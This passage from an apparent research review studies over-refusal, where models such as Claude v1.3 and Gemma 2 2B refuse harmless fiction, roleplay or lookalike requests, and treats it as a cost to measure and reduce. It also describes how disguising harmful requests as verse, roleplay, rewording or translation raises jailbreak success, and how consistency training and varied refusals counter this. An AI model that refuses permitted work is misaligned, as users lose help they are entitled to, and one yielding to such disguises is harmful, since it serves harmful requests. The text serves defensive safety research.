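Varying the safety examples cut the average attack success rate from 41% to 12%, while scores on four tests of general ability barely changed. This is strong evidence for mismatched generalization, at least for grammar, because the model could understand all eight forms throughout and the variation changed the range of forms in which it had seen refusals.

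The attack success rate for conditionals fell from 85% to 8%. The paper's introduction describes this as the fall in the worst-case rate, but after the varied training plain commands had the highest rate, at 23%, up from zero. The researchers think this rate rose because fewer of the safety examples were commands, while most of the other training still taught the model to obey commands. If so, developers should add varied examples without reducing the number of plain commands.

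Consistency training doesn't require anyone to write new refusals. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's answer to a plain request, then trained the model to give the same answer when the request was wrapped in a jailbreak. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less vulnerable to jailbreaks. Training on the text of the answer worked better than training the model's internal activity to match its activity on the plain request.

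Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model learn from its own attempts instead. The model answers the disguised request $\tilde{x}$, and a frozen copy of it scores every token of that answer as if it were replying to the plain request $x$. Training reduces the average of

$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

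where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy. Suppose the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 after the disguised request, but the copy gives it 0.006 after the plain one. The difference is log 100, or about 4.6, so training makes "Sure" less likely.

The resulting models resisted about 99% of attempts by an attacker that adapted to them. The size of the improvement is unclear because the abstract reports that the older kind of consistency training resisted 87% of attacks, while the introduction reports that 87% of attacks succeeded against it. The older method also lowered scores on a mathematics test by up to 28 points, and the new one largely avoided this loss.

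Both studies used jailbreaks such as roleplay, so they don't show how much consistency training would help with verse or jargon.

### What happens to harmless requests?

A model trained to respond consistently across styles will repeat its mistakes as well as its good judgement, so if it wrongly refuses a plain question, it will learn to refuse the same question in verse. It may also become too suspicious of fiction. Han and colleagues include a refusal to write a film scene about a scam among their examples of success. That refusal may be right if the dialogue would work as a real script for fraud, but plenty of crime films contain such scenes.

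No one seems to have a good measurement of how often current models refuse harmless poems, short stories, or questions about art history or medicine. Jordan found that six commercial models were close to perfect on the older over-refusal tests in August 2026. Those tests are mostly plain questions containing alarming words, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a model accepts harmless poems.

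The evidence on creative wording is indirect. In one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, words such as "whimsical" lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so creative wording doesn't necessarily make a harmless request more likely to be refused. In 2023, Claude v1.3 refused a harmless roleplay question about a unicorn, which looks like an early case of a model becoming more robust but less willing to engage with harmless fiction.

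For technical questions, the kind of help requested seems to matter more than the subject. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared completely in 263 cases. This helps curious readers, but is less useful to security staff or doctors who need the practical version.

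Rewording can also make a model refuse a harmless request. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts in four ways. Depending on the model, 6% to 18% of the prompts were answered in their original form but refused in at least one rewording. In a separate set of harmful prompts, 5% to 13% went from a safe response to an unsafe one in at least one rewording. These counts exclude changes in the opposite direction, so they show that behaviour is unstable but not that rewording raises over-refusal on average.

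Klerings and colleagues found a more direct link between the two kinds of error. Gemma 2 2B refused harmful requests most often when they were phrased as commands or statements, but it also refused 25% of harmless lookalikes phrased as commands and 30% of those phrased as statements. It refused 8% to 17% of the lookalikes in the other six forms. Making the model refuse more harmful requests in those six forms could therefore make it refuse more harmless ones as well. The researchers don't report false refusals for the model they trained on varied forms, so it is unknown whether this happened.

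### Can training avoid the cost?

Some over-refusal comes from how developers write the refusals in training data. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock sentence, such as an apology, and the reason that follows. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the refusals. The table shows how often two of the models answered harmless questions from XSTest, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", and their average rate of harmful answers on four jailbreak benchmarks.

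| Refusals in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Llama 3.1 8B: jailbreaks | Mistral 7B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 25% | 56% | 27% |
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 21% | 49% | 16% |
| Reason only | 71% | 20% | 75% | 15% |

Dropping the stock sentence greatly reduced false refusals without making the models easier to jailbreak. However, compliance with one set of openly harmful requests rose slightly, from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral.

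Repeating the same opening in every refusal seems to cause much of the over-refusal. Llama answered only 44% of the harmless questions when every refusal began with "Thank you for asking!" instead of the apology. Writing the apology in 15 ways raised the figure from 39% to 55%. A fixed opening apparently makes a model more likely to link refusal with surface features of the request. More varied refusals might therefore reduce dependence on style too, but Kim and Kim didn't test requests in different registers.

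The choice of harmless examples also matters. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), 248 harmless examples built around wording that tends to trigger refusals gave a better balance between safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 general ones. A developer who adds refusals of harmful poems should probably also add harmless poems on similar subjects, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse verse in general.

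### An evaluation that could separate the causes

A better experiment would start with 200 harmful requests and a harmless twin for each, on a similar topic and with the same alarming words, as the balloon question is to a question about blowing up a building. Researchers would write every request in each combination of these versions:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Harmful, harmless |
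| Register | Everyday prose, verse, legal prose, slang |
| Polish | Plain, polished, clumsy |

That makes 4,800 prompts, or 24,000 answers per model with five attempts at each. If the difference in refusal rate between two registers had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across requests, the estimate of the average difference would be accurate to within about 4 points.

To control for length and wording, all versions of a request would be nearly the same length and share the key terms that name the act and its object. This removes some of a register's character, so a smaller test should replace those terms in both prose and verse to measure how much vocabulary contributes to the effect. People who don't judge the answers should check that each version still asks for the same thing, because rewriting can change a request's intent. Zhou and colleagues found that 92% to 94% of their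 paraphrased, translated and mixed-language requests kept the original intent, but only 82% of those with an indirect framing did. Every model should receive the same prewritten text, as in their study.

Researchers would use separate harmless tasks to measure each model's skill in each register. They would ask the model to summarise a text in that register accurately in plain language, which tests reading, and to express set content in the register, which tests writing. On open models, they could also calculate each prompt's perplexity to measure familiarity separately from skill and polish.

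Refusal and harmfulness need separate scores, because a model can refuse less often and still give fewer harmful answers. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, translating requests into Chinese lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate from 71% to 59% and its rate of harmful answers from 15% to 8%.

The StrongREJECT rubric, which *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reprints, scores refusal separately from how convincing and specific an answer is. However, it has the judge choose the higher score when unsure, which could exaggerate harm in registers that are hard to judge. Human readers should settle those cases. For requests with both an innocent and a harmful reading, *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses the labels "unsafe", "over-refusal" and "appropriate", which would also work here.

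The main result for each register $r$ would be the gap between two refusal rates,

$$D_r = R_r(\text{harmful}) - R_r(\text{harmless}).$$

Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful poems and 10% of harmless ones, a gap of 50 points. After new safety training, it refuses 85% of the harmful poems and 40% of the harmless ones. It now gives fewer harmful answers, but the gap has shrunk to 45 points, so refusing more poems of every kind accounts for much of the improvement.

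A direct test of the skill hypothesis would compare the skill scores with refusal rates on harmful requests, controlling for polish and perplexity. If gaps in safety training are the cause instead, adding to that training both refusals and harmless examples in a weak register should increase the difference between the model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests in that register, without changing its skill.
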